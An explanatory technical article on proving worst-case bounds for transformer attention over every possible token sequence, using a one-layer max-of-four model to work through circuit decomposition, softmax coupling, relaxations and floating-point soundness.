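# Worst-case bounds on transformer attention and softmax over all possible token sequences

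## What does it mean to bound attention over every possible input?

To bound attention over every possible input is to prove that no input sequence can push a transformer's attention layer past a stated limit. A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and, most commonly, predicts the next one. Today's large language models are transformers. Attention is the component that lets one position in the sequence draw on the others, and its central step is a function called softmax. The symbols come from a finite list, so a transformer that reads sequences of a fixed length n, drawn from V symbols, has V^n possible inputs. Anyone who has the trained weights (the numbers set by training) can therefore seek a proof that covers all of these inputs. The difficulty is completing the proof in far fewer than V^n steps.

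### From tokens to logits

A transformer's vocabulary is a finite set of symbols called tokens. In language models, tokens are usually pieces of words such as "ing" or "pre" (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). The model stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token. Many models, including the one studied below, also store a learned vector for every position. Adding the two gives a vector that encodes both the token and its position.

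An attention head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for each position. Suppose we want the output at the last position, which we call the query position. The head takes the inner product of that position's query with the key of each position in turn, its own included, and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The result is the attention score of that position, written z. Softmax then turns the n scores into n attention weights:

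p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

The attention weights are positive and sum to 1, and the head uses them to average the value vectors. In a model with a single attention layer and nothing after it, the model adds this average to the query position's own embedding, and a final matrix turns the sum into logits, one number for each candidate answer. The model predicts the answer with the highest logit. Because the sum includes the query position's embedding, the query token also affects the logits through a direct path that skips the head.

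For a worst-case argument we can forget most of the vectors. Fix the right answer and one wrong answer. Attending to a given position pushes the wrong answer's logit above the right one's by some amount, and from here on "value" means that single number. A positive value is bad. The head contribution, s, is the attention-weighted average of the values:

s = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n

Here is a made-up case with four positions. The second version has a different token at position 1, with the same value as the old one but a higher score.

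| Position | Value | Score | Weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.40 |

At first, s is about −2.48, so the head favours the right answer. After the change, s is about +0.36, so the head favours the wrong one. Positions 2 to 4 hold the same tokens, yet all three lose weight because every score appears in the denominator of every weight. The worst case is the largest s that any choice of tokens can produce.

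### The running model

Most of the worked results concern one very small transformer from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). It has one layer, one head and none of the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that ordinary transformers place after attention. Its vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and its vectors have 32 entries. Its task is to output the largest of K = 4 input numbers. The answer is right when the true maximum has a higher logit than each of the other 63 integers.

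The researchers trained 151 copies of the transformer from different random starting points. Each copy saw 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible ones. They chose K = 4 because it was the longest input length at which they could still run every sequence and so measure the true accuracy, which averages 0.9992 over the copies. They deliberately used a toy task because formal reasoning about software takes a lot of work, and they wanted to know whether anyone could prove facts about a trained transformer with less computation than running it on every input.

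### All sequences, rather than a sample or a neighbourhood

Testing is the usual way to evaluate a model, and it estimates average accuracy well. But a model with an accuracy of 0.9992 still gets roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong, and a test of 1,000 random sequences would include none of those errors about 45% of the time. A larger test would estimate the error rate more precisely, but it would still guarantee nothing about any sequence outside the sample, and a person trying to break the model doesn't pick sequences at random.

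Robustness verification is an established line of work that also proves properties of networks, but mostly narrower ones. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such verifier for transformers. The method starts from one sentence that the model classifies correctly, lets the embeddings of chosen words move by up to a distance ε, and computes a lower bound on the gap between the right class's score and the wrong one's. If the bound is positive, no movement within that distance changes the prediction. The guarantee covers infinitely many points, most of which are not the embedding of any word, but they all lie close to a single sentence, so each new sentence needs its own proof.

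Six years later, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still certify small balls around given sentences. Their sentences come from sentiment-analysis data, and they describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

Enlarging the ball to contain the whole vocabulary is possible in principle, but it worsens the approximations these verifiers rely on. An attention score is a sum of products q·k in which both factors vary. Shi and colleagues replace each product by a flat plane that lies above it. The gap between plane and product can be as large as the width of q's range times the width of k's range, so doubling both ranges quadruples the possible error. The finite vocabulary offers a better approach, because each position of the running model has only 64 possible tokens, and the weights give the exact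 score and value of each.

### What running everything costs

The direct way to cover all sequences is to run them all. For the running model this takes about 2^47 floating-point operations, which is feasible. Each extra position multiplies the number of sequences by 64, and the cost climbs accordingly. The estimates by Gross and colleagues for a vocabulary of 64 are:

| K | Number of sequences | Operations to run them all |
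|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^24 | 2^47 |
| 5 | 2^30 | 2^54 |
| 10 | 2^60 | 2^86 |
| 20 | 2^120 | 2^148 |

The last figure is about 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. For K = 20, the true accuracy (0.995) is itself estimated from samples. One of the proofs in the same study covers all 2^120 sequences in under two minutes, but the accuracy it guarantees is somewhat below the true accuracy.

Vocabulary size matters as much as length. The language model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, so it has 1.6 × 10^21 possible four-token inputs, around a hundred trillion times as many as the running model has.

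### The form of a proof

Gross and colleagues build each proof from a theorem, Q, and a computation, C. C takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q is the theorem that, for any weights, this number is no greater than the model's true accuracy over all sequences. The proof for one trained model is Q together with a record of running C on that model's weights. People prove Q once, on paper, and a computer runs C separately for each of the 151 copies. The record of C makes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measure proof length by the number of operations C needs.

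All the interesting cases lie between two extremes. If C ignores the weights and returns 0, Q is trivially true and the proof is worthless. If C runs the model on every sequence and counts the right answers, the result is exact, and Q is again trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition.

Because Q holds for any weights, the proof is valid even if its designer is wrong about how the model works. For example, the designer of C might believe that the head attends mostly to large numbers, and might choose shortcuts that exploit this. If some copy of the model behaves differently, C returns a low but still valid bound for it.

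A bound over every possible input must be sound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true. For a bound, this means that no input violates it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a computation that always returns 0 gives a sound lower bound on accuracy. We therefore also want the bound to be tight, meaning that some input comes close to it. For accuracy, Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the ratio of the proved accuracy to the true accuracy.

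Pessimizing a quantity means replacing it with its worst possible value. This shortens C because the quantity no longer has to be tracked. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation of a network by setting the parts it leaves out to zero, or to their average, and checking that the model still performs well. Pessimizing is a stricter test because it gives those parts the most harmful values they could take. If the answer is still right, it is right for every input that could have produced those parts.

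When several quantities each take their worst value independently, there may be no real sequence that produces the combination. The argument then covers a relaxation, a larger and easier set of cases that includes every real input. In outline, Gross and colleagues pair each real sequence with one or more relaxed cases. They give each relaxed case a pessimistic score, chosen so that the model does at least as well on a real sequence as the score of some case paired with it. Then they prove that the lowest score over all relaxed cases occurs within a small list of extreme ones, so C only has to check that list.

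The usefulness of the bound depends on the choice of relaxation. One relaxation allows the four positions in the first table to have any positive weights that sum to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so s is at most 5. This bound is sound but useless, because the relaxation lets the head put almost no weight on the position that holds the answer. Gross and colleagues note that this relaxation certifies an accuracy of 0% for the running model. The weights that softmax can produce are far more restricted, and using more of that restriction gives better bounds.

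Certified accuracy is the share of all V^n possible inputs on which a proof guarantees the right answer. If it is 0.95, then on the other 5% of sequences the model may be wrong, or the bound may be too loose to prove it right. Verifiers of local robustness report a similar-sounding but different figure. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, for example, gives the fraction of test-set points that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. Proofs of certified accuracy over all inputs divide the sequences into groups and bound each group, so they also give a guarantee for inputs that are not uniformly random, though it can be weak if the likely inputs fall in groups with loose bounds.

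### Real numbers and floating point

This argument has a gap because Q is a theorem about real numbers, while the computer runs both C and the model in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Szász and colleagues give a minimal example: 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in single precision and to 1 in double. Gross and colleagues explain that closing the gap requires a bound ε on the rounding error in C and a bound ε′ on how much rounding changes the model's accuracy. The guarantee then drops from b to b − ε − ε′. They expected that both bounds could be found with existing methods and left the work for later.

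According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that current verifiers produce. Murray's experiments on image classifiers tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions but assumes that the network does too. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of around a millionth or less, and a search at the usual perturbation sizes found none among the test images. Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier, adding a huge constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had a nearby image that the network classified differently.

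The running model is small and nobody tampered with its weights, so rounding is probably harmless here. It can change the model's answer only where the best wrong logit almost ties with the right one. Given a sound figure for the rounding error, we could rule out its effect on the certified accuracies by counting only the sequences whose bound exceeds zero by more than that error. Murray's method gives such a figure for dense networks with simple activation functions, but it does not extend to softmax. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) bound the rounding error of a whole transformer, including softmax, but found their worst-case bound "practically vacuous" on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. The running model should be much easier, with one layer and 32-entry vectors. Until someone does the calculation, its certified accuracies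 are, strictly speaking, proven only for an idealised version that uses real arithmetic.

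## How is an attention head split into parts that can be bounded separately?

To bound the head contribution s, we need the score and the value that every token would have at every position. In the running model, both come from products of a few weight matrices, which we can compute once, before looking at any sequence. Some of these products determine the attention scores and the others determine the values, so we can study the two groups separately.

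### Three paths to the logits

Write E(t) for the embedding of token t and P(i) for the embedding of position i. Position i enters the head as the vector x_i = E(t_i) + P(i), a row of 32 numbers, and stacking the four rows gives a matrix X. Call the 32 × 32 matrices for queries, keys and values W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the final 32 × 64 matrix that produces the logits U. One more 32 × 32 matrix, W_O, maps the head's output back into the space of the embeddings. If we substitute each step into the next, the output at the query position n is:

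logits = softmax(x_n W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √32) · X W_V W_O U + x_n U

The product x_n W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ is the QK circuit, which determines the attention scores. The product X W_V W_O U is the OV circuit. Its i-th row gives the amount that full attention to position i would add to each logit. The last term, x_n U, is the direct path.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of reading a transformer as a sum with one term for each route from the tokens to the logits. The sum comes from writing the model as a product with one factor per layer and multiplying it out. The paper also suggests a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the model's nonlinearity is in the attention weights.

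The formula also shows that a single head can't set its effect independently for every combination of query, attended and output token. The QK circuit depends only on the query and attended tokens, and the OV circuit only on the attended and output tokens. This causes errors in language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The restriction helps with proofs because two tables of 64 × 64 entries replace one table of 64 × 64 × 64. With a language model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, though, even a two-way table has 2.5 billion entries.

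### Separating tokens from positions

Elhage and colleagues mostly left positions out of their equations, since several competing ways of encoding them existed. A bound over all sequences has to include them, and Gross and colleagues do so with a small rearrangement. Let P̄ be the average of the four position embeddings. Then:

x_i = (E(t_i) + P̄) + (P(i) − P̄)

The first bracket depends only on the token and the second only on the position. The two copies of P̄ cancel, so the equation is exact. The query is always at the last position, so its position embedding never changes and we can add that embedding, rather than an average, to the query token's embedding.

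Ē is the token embeddings with P̄ added, P̂ is the position embeddings with P̄ subtracted, and E_q is the token embeddings with P(n) added. Multiplying out the formula for the logits gives five matrices, each named after the initials of its factors.

| Matrix | Product | Size | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_q W_Q W_Kᵀ Ēᵀ | 64 × 64 | Score that a query token gives to a token, before division by √32 |
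| EQKP | E_q W_Q W_Kᵀ P̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | Adjustment to that score for the position |
| EVOU | Ē W_V W_O U | 64 × 64 | What attending to a token adds to each logit |
| PVOU | P̂ W_V W_O U | 4 × 64 | What attending to a position adds to each logit |
| EU | E_q U | 64 × 64 | What the query token adds to each logit through the direct path |

Suppose the query token is 40 and position 2 holds the number 17. The score of position 2 is exactly (EQKE(40, 17) + EQKP(40, 2)) / √32. If the head attended only to position 2, it would add the sum of row 17 of EVOU and row 2 of PVOU to the logits. The five matrices hold 12,800 numbers, more than the 8,320 weights they come from. A computer can use them to reproduce the model's output on any of the 16.8 million sequences by looking up entries, applying softmax once and taking a weighted sum.

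Moving any fixed vector from the position part to the token part leaves the total unchanged. Gross and colleagues chose the average because it keeps the position part small, which matters for their bounds that take less compute. Some of these bounds add the worst case of each part, even when the two occur at different wrong answers. For example, suppose every position raises wrong answer A by 10, every token lowers A by 10, and neither changes wrong answer B. The total effect on both answers is zero. But the worst position effect is 10 (at A) and the worst token effect is 0 (at B), so the bound is 10. If we first move the average position effect into the token part, both parts become zero and so does the bound.

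### Four quantities for each case

Now fix a query token q, a right answer m and a wrong answer r. Four lists of numbers then describe everything the head can do:

- a_t = EQKE(q, t) / √32, the part of the score that comes from token t
- b_i = EQKP(q, i) / √32, the part of the score that comes from position i
- v_t = EVOU(t, r) − EVOU(t, m), the value of token t
- w_i = PVOU(i, r) − PVOU(i, m), the value of position i

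A position i that holds token t has the score a_t + b_i and the value v_t + w_i. The head contribution is therefore:

s = Σ (v_t + w_i) e^(a_t + b_i) / Σ e^(a_t + b_i)

Both sums run over the four positions, and t stands for the token at position i. The wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's is then:

Δ = s + EU(q, r) − EU(q, m)

The model ranks m above r exactly when Δ is negative. The two EU terms are constants once q, m and r are fixed, so we can look them up. Only s depends on the other tokens, so it is the only term we need to bound.

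The query token cannot exceed the maximum, which leaves 2,080 possible pairs of q and m. Each pair has 63 wrong answers, so there are 131,040 cases. The number of cases does not grow with the length of the sequence, but the search inside each case, over all the ways to fill the remaining positions, does.

We bound the differences between logits rather than each logit separately because a change shared by all logits doesn't affect the prediction. For example, if attending to some token raises all 64 logits by 20, the 20 cancels in the difference v_t. Separate bounds would allow for the wrong answer's logit rising by 20 while the right answer's logit did not.

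Gross and colleagues add some practical reasons for working with differences of logits. A difference of logits is a sum over paths, so the contributions of the head and the direct path add. These differences also determine the log-loss, the usual measure of how much probability a model gives to the right answer, so the method extends from accuracy to log-loss with little extra work. Finally, the designer of a proof can look for the worst wrong answer on each path separately, which takes less computation, or after adding the paths, which gives a tighter bound.

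### What the trained matrices look like

The split holds for any weights, but the tightness of a bound depends on their values. In the 151 trained copies, these values are simple and vary little from copy to copy.

Gross and colleagues examined EQKE with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column of numbers times one row of numbers, and its singular value measures its size. The first singular value of EQKE averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. EQKE is therefore almost entirely one pattern, so a low-rank approximation of it can be computed with little computation. The pattern's entries on the query side are all close to 1/8, while those on the other side rise steadily with the size of the attended number. So the head attends more to larger numbers, to nearly the same degree whatever the query token is.

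On average, the score a_t rises by 1.24 when t goes up by one, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. We can use this slope to see how well the head picks out the maximum. Suppose the maximum appears once and the other three positions all hold the same smaller number. Ignoring position effects, the maximum gets:

| Gap between the maximum and the other number | Attention on the maximum |
|---|---|
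| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 93% |

So the difficult sequences are those in which other numbers come close to the maximum.

Position has much less influence on the scores. The entries of EQKP, divided by √32, have an average absolute value of 0.31. (Their signed average over the four positions is zero by construction.) The difference between position scores of +0.31 and −0.31 is about half the score change from one step in token size. When Gross and colleagues set all the position scores to zero, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

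Position rarely matters, but it may still decide a few near-ties. A sound bound must therefore include b and w, though loose bounds on them are enough.

EVOU mostly copies the number the head attends to, raising that number's logit about 21.7 more than it raises the others on average. For numbers above roughly 6 or 7, no other logit rises as much. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but this affects few sequences, since only 2,401 of the 16.8 million (0.014%) consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

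However, an average gap of 21.7 is a poor guide to the gap for the worst wrong answer. In the one copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to the maximum puts the right answer at least 7 ahead of every wrong one about 96% of the time. The largest and smallest entries within a single row of EVOU typically differ by about 43, so v_t could in principle be that high for a token other than the maximum. If that token is one below the maximum, it gets about 1/3.4 of the maximum's attention, and its push of up to 13 could outweigh the lead of 7. If it is three below, the push shrinks to about 1. A useful bound therefore has to track v_t fairly carefully for tokens close to the maximum, but can be much rougher for the rest.

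The two remaining matrices matter little. PVOU is negligible, like EQKP. The entries of EU average about 2.5 in size, and in the closely studied copy they mainly favour larger numbers, regardless of the query token. This bias is sensible because larger numbers are more often the maximum. EU also slightly favours the query token itself as the answer.

### Where the split fails

The score has the form a_t + b_i because the model adds a position vector to a token vector and the head takes that sum directly as input. Most current language models differ from this in at least one way.

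One departure is rotary position encoding, which Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, describe as the dominant approach in many frontier models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Instead of adding a position vector, these models group the entries of each query and key vector into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the position. Each pair then contributes this amount to the score:

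μ_q μ_k cos(δθ + φ_k − φ_q)

Here μ_q and μ_k are the lengths of the two-entry pieces of the query and the key, φ_q and φ_k are their angles before rotation, δ is the distance between the two positions, and θ is a fixed frequency. The token determines μ_k and φ_k, and the position determines δ, so the cosine depends on both the token and the position.

No sum a_t + b_i can match this, even for a single pair. Suppose the lengths are 1, φ_q = 0, and φ_k is 0 for token A and 180° for token B. At distance zero, A scores 1 and B scores −1, but at a distance where δθ = 180°, the scores are swapped. If the score were a_t + b_i, A's score minus B's would be the same at every position.

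Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that the mixing can also lower a model's accuracy. They trained two transformers to find the character a given number of places left or right of a named one. The transformer with rotary encoding reached 11% accuracy, and the other, with their own encoding, which removes the token's angle from the cosine, reached 95%. But their encoding would not restore the additive split, because it multiplies a token factor by a position factor.

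Rotary encoding causes only limited problems for bounding a one-layer model. With the query token fixed, there are still only 64 × 4 combinations of token and position, and we can compute the exact score of each. Rotary encoding doesn't change the value vectors, so w disappears. However, we can no longer use arguments that rely on a position having the same effect on every token's score.

Layer normalization is another obstacle. Before a vector reaches the next component, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned weight and bias. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the subtraction, the weight and the bias can be folded into neighbouring layers. The division cannot, because the spread is different for each vector. Before the head, the spread depends on the token and the position together,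 so we again need a table with one entry per combination, this time for the values as well as the scores.

Models usually normalize once more just before U. The spread at that point depends on the whole sequence, but dividing by it scales all the logit differences by the same positive factor. Unless the layer has a bias, this division cannot change which answer has the largest logit.

Another option is to remove the normalization. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model, and the validation loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. The direct effect of each component on the logits can then be calculated exactly, but a proof about an edited model would not cover the original. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, keep both rotary encoding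 and layer normalization in their one-layer model and bound the model by other means.

Earlier layers complicate the split the most. Several heads in the same layer don't complicate it, because their outputs add and each head has its own a, b, v and w. But a head in the second layer reads vectors to which the first layer has already added its output. Elhage and colleagues also expand the second layer's QK circuit into paths, and most of the resulting terms contain first-layer attention weights, on the query side, the key side or both. The vector at the query position therefore depends on every token in the sequence, and so does every score computed from it. An exact table of second-layer scores would in general need an entry for each sequence, and building it would take as much work as running the model on all of them.

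## Why can the worst case not be found one position at a time?

The lists a, b, v and w give the score and value of every token at every position. Choosing the most harmful token for each position separately doesn't give the worst case, because softmax divides every weight by a total over all positions.

### The weighted-average bound

The simplest bound on the head contribution s, mentioned earlier, is the largest of the values v_1, …, v_n. Call it M. Since the attention weights sum to 1:

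M − s = p_1 (M − v_1) + p_2 (M − v_2) + … + p_n (M − v_n)

No term on the right is negative, so s is at most M. The same argument with the smallest value bounds s from below.

In the running model this proves almost nothing. Suppose the maximum is 40, another position holds 25, and we want to rule out 25 as the model's answer. The head copies what it attends to, so token 25 typically has a value of around 22, far too much for the direct path to cancel. The bound therefore can't rule out 25, even though token 25 actually gets about a hundred-millionth of the attention that token 40 gets. Nearly every sequence with two different numbers in it has the same problem. The main exceptions are the 64 sequences that repeat a single number, and 64 out of 16.8 million rounds to the 0% accuracy that Gross and colleagues report.

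An obvious fix is to bound each attention weight separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for small changes to a single input, and gives a three-token example in which the first token's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Attention weights must sum to 1, and the lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2. If we treated the limits as independent, the first two weights could both be 0.5, and we couldn't prove that the head attends most to the first token.

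Such limits are much wider over all sequences, because a position in the running model can get nearly all the attention or nearly none, depending on the tokens at the other positions.

### What one token does to the average

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) attributes this to softmax, which "couples all tokens". We can see this coupling by changing one position and keeping the others fixed.

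Call e^z, the amount that a position with score z adds to the softmax denominator, its exponential weight. Let D be the total exponential weight of the other positions, and let r be the attention-weighted average of their values. (The wrong answer stays fixed from here on, so r no longer stands for it.) If the remaining position holds a token with value v and score a + b, then:

s = (rD + v e^(a+b)) / (D + e^(a+b)) = r + (v − r) · e^(a+b) / (D + e^(a+b))

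We leave out the position value w, which is small and would only add to v. The last fraction is the token's attention weight, which determines how far the token moves the average from r towards v.

In the earlier example, the values are 5, 2, −1 and −4, and the last three positions have r = −2.73 and D = 30.2. The token at position 1 has a value 7.73 above r. With a score of 0, it gets 3.2% of the attention and raises the average by 0.25, to −2.48. With a score of 3, it gets 39.9% and raises the average by 3.09, to 0.36.

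The harm a token does depends on its value and on how much attention it receives, and both effects depend on every other position. A token with a value of −2 favours the right answer, but it makes the result worse if the other tokens average −10, while a token with a value of 1 improves the result if the others average 3. The amount of attention a token receives for a given score depends on D.

In one step of a proof, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi differentiate the average with respect to one position's exponential weight and find that the sign of the derivative never changes as that weight grows. In the notation used here, that sign is the sign of v − r, so extra attention to a token does harm if its value v is above r and helps if it is below. Because r depends on the tokens at the other positions, we can't tell whether a higher score at one position is good or bad until we know those tokens.

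The formula also applies to deleting a token. Language models keep the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in memory, and engineers look for tokens they can delete to save space. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting a token with attention weight p changes the head's output by p/(1 − p) times the difference between the output and the token's value vector. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token matters only if it gets some attention and its value vector differs from the current output.

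The effects of several deletions don't simply add, because each deletion raises the weights of the tokens that remain. Choosing the set of tokens whose joint deletion changes the output least is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. DropKV therefore scores each token as if it were the only one deleted. On small sets, where Zhang and colleagues could try every choice, this shortcut changed the output by at most 1.16 times the smallest possible amount in the median case, and by at most 1.43 times in 95% of cases. That accuracy may well be enough for saving memory, but a proof about every input must also cover the other 5%. Finding the largest average is easier than finding the smallest change, because the smallest change may depend on deletions that cancel each other out.

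### Two tokens that change places

Here is a made-up head with one fixed position and some number of free positions. The fixed position holds the right answer, a token with v = −10 and a = 2. Each free position holds either token A, with v = 2 and a = 0, or token B, with v = 1 and a = 1. All the position scores b are zero. A has the worse value, but B gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

With one free position, the only other token is the right one, so r = −10 and D = e² ≈ 7.39. A's value is 12 above r, and A gets 12% of the attention, so it raises the average by 1.43. B's value is 11 above r, but B is worse because it gets 27% of the attention and raises the average by 2.96.

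With more free positions, we only need to compare all A with all B, because Gross and colleagues prove that some sequence with the same token in every free position is always the worst.

| Free positions | s, all A | s, all B | Right token's weight, all A | Right token's weight, all B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.57 | −7.04 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 10 | −3.10 | −1.35 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 48 | 0.399 | 0.410 | 0.133 | 0.054 |
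| 49 | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.131 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 1.174 | 0.709 | 0.069 | 0.026 |

B remains worse up to 48 free positions, and A is worse from 49 onwards.

Replacing a single A with a B adds e − 1 ≈ 1.718 to the total exponential weight and e − 2 ≈ 0.718 to the weighted sum of the values. This has the same effect as adding a token with a value of 0.718/1.718 ≈ 0.418, which raises any average below 0.418 and lowers any average above it. Both averages are below 0.418 with 48 free positions and above it with 49.

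B harms the output mainly by drawing attention away from the correct token. When there is one free position, B can take a lot of attention from that token. When there are 49, the correct token gets only 13% of the attention even if all of them hold A, so the values of the tokens that get the other 87% matter more. Gross and colleagues warn of this trade-off, noting that the worst case may include a "less bad" token if that token draws enough attention away from the correct one.

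According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), if the vocabulary is finite, every attention weight in a head that attends to the whole sequence must shrink as the sequence grows. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives an exact formula for the target position's weight in a head whose scores depend only on relative position. At length L, the weight is 1/(1 + (L − 1)c), where c is the average exponential weight of the other positions divided by the target's. The same algebra applies to the made-up head, with c = e^(−2) for A and c = e^(−1) for B, and gives the last two columns of the table. As the number of free positions grows, s tends to 2 for A and to 1 for B. In a long enough sequence, the worst token is the one with the highest value, whatever its score.

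A reversal can also happen in a short sequence. Suppose the right token has a value of −1 and an exponential weight of 1. The free positions all hold either a token with value 3 and exponential weight 0.5, or a token with value 1.5 and exponential weight 2. With one free position, the token with value 1.5 is worse (a weighted average of 0.67 against 0.33). The running model has three free positions besides the query position, and with three, the token with value 3 is worse (1.40 against 1.14).

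It is unsound to ignore the coupling, find the worst token for a single free position, and copy it to all the others. In the example with A and B, this method fills every free position with B. With 100 free positions, that gives s = 0.709, whereas filling them all with A gives 1.174. If the direct path favoured the right answer by 0.9, we would declare the model correct on every sequence, but it would be wrong on the one filled with A.

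Adding up the worst effect of each position gives a valid but loose bound. One free position alone can raise the average by at most 2.96, so n of them can raise it by at most 2.96n, because each extra token only reduces the share that the others get. This bound proves that s is negative for at most three free positions, but s stays negative for up to 27.

The positions interact only through the average, s. If we knew the worst-case s, we could fill each free position separately with the token that has the largest (v − s)e^a. That token is B at s = 0.410 and A at s = 0.428. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use this kind of separation in their proof. The separation doesn't give us the answer directly, because s is the number we are trying to find.

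### What a useful relaxation must do

The proof therefore needs a relaxation that respects the coupling, and Gross and colleagues give three requirements for it.

A worst-case bound must cover every set of attention weights that a real sequence can produce. Otherwise it may be unsound, as our bound was when we considered only sequences filled with B.

Gross and colleagues use relaxations whose extremes must occur at sequences we can identify in advance, where the extreme tokens get as much weight as possible in some well-defined sense. They call these relaxations "convex" because, as in convex optimisation, a case that no small change can make worse is a worst case overall. Most optimisers search for the extreme while they run, but Gross and colleagues locate it beforehand by proof, in theorem Q.

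Finally, computing the extremes must take little compute. The weighted-average bound takes very little and covers every achievable set of weights, but its extreme puts all the attention on the worst token, which never happens in a sequence that contains the right token.

A relaxation can also lose the connection between a token's score and its value. If a verifier uses only the highest value and the highest score that a free position can have, it must allow for a token with A's value and B's score, even though no such token exists. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list this among the remaining weaknesses of their verifier. They also note that it can combine worst cases that no single input produces together.

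For the head with tokens A and B, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Most free positions for which it proves that s is negative |
|---|---|
| Weighted-average bound | 0 |
| Worst effect of each position, added up | 3 |
| A's value combined with B's score | 13 |
| Exact worst case | 27 |

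## What follows from knowing only the range of each attention score?

Suppose we know only that the attention score of position i lies between a lowest value l_i and a highest value u_i. Finding this range takes little computation because, for a fixed query token, we need to check the score of each token the position may hold only once. The ranges give exact limits on any single attention weight, but only a loose bound on the head contribution s.

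### The range of one weight

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_j) gives:

p_j = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(z_i − z_j)), where the sum runs over the other positions i

Raising z_j makes every term in the sum smaller, so p_j grows. Raising any other score makes p_j shrink. The largest weight therefore occurs when position j has its highest score and all the others have their lowest, and the smallest weight occurs in the opposite case:

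largest p_j = e^(u_j) / (e^(u_j) + Σ e^(l_i))

smallest p_j = e^(l_j) / (e^(l_j) + Σ e^(u_i))

Suppose the earlier made-up head with tokens A and B now has 20 free positions. The right token's score is always 2, and each free position scores 0 if it holds A or 1 if it holds B. The right token then gets between 12.0% and 27.0% of the attention, and each free position gets between 1.7% and 9.3%. Real sequences reach all four limits. For example, a free position gets 9.3% when it holds B and the other 19 hold A.

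*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) computes such ranges in logarithms, because the exponentials of large scores can overflow. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write the range in terms of the differences z_i − z_j, which can make it narrower. Suppose there are only two scores, both between 0 and 5, and they never differ by more than 1. The separate ranges limit the first weight to between 0.7% and 99.3%, while the limit on the difference narrows this to between 27% and 73%.

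### The extremes do not occur together

Position 1 gets its largest weight only when position 2 has its lowest score, but position 2 must have its highest score to get its own largest weight. Unless the scores are fixed, no sequence can give both positions their largest weights. In the example, the largest weights of the 20 free positions add up to 187% of the attention.

A bound on s that ignores the fact that the attention weights sum to 1 is worse than the weighted-average bound of 2. It gives every free position its largest weight and the value 2, and the right token its smallest weight and the value −10, for a total of 2.54. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives a much tighter bound. The right token gets at least 12.0% of the attention, so the free positions share at most 88.0%, and s is at most −1.20 + 1.76 ≈ 0.564.

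| What the bound uses | Bound on s, 20 free positions |
|---|---|
| Range of each weight, and the highest value | 2.54 |
| The same, with weights that sum to 1 | 0.564 |
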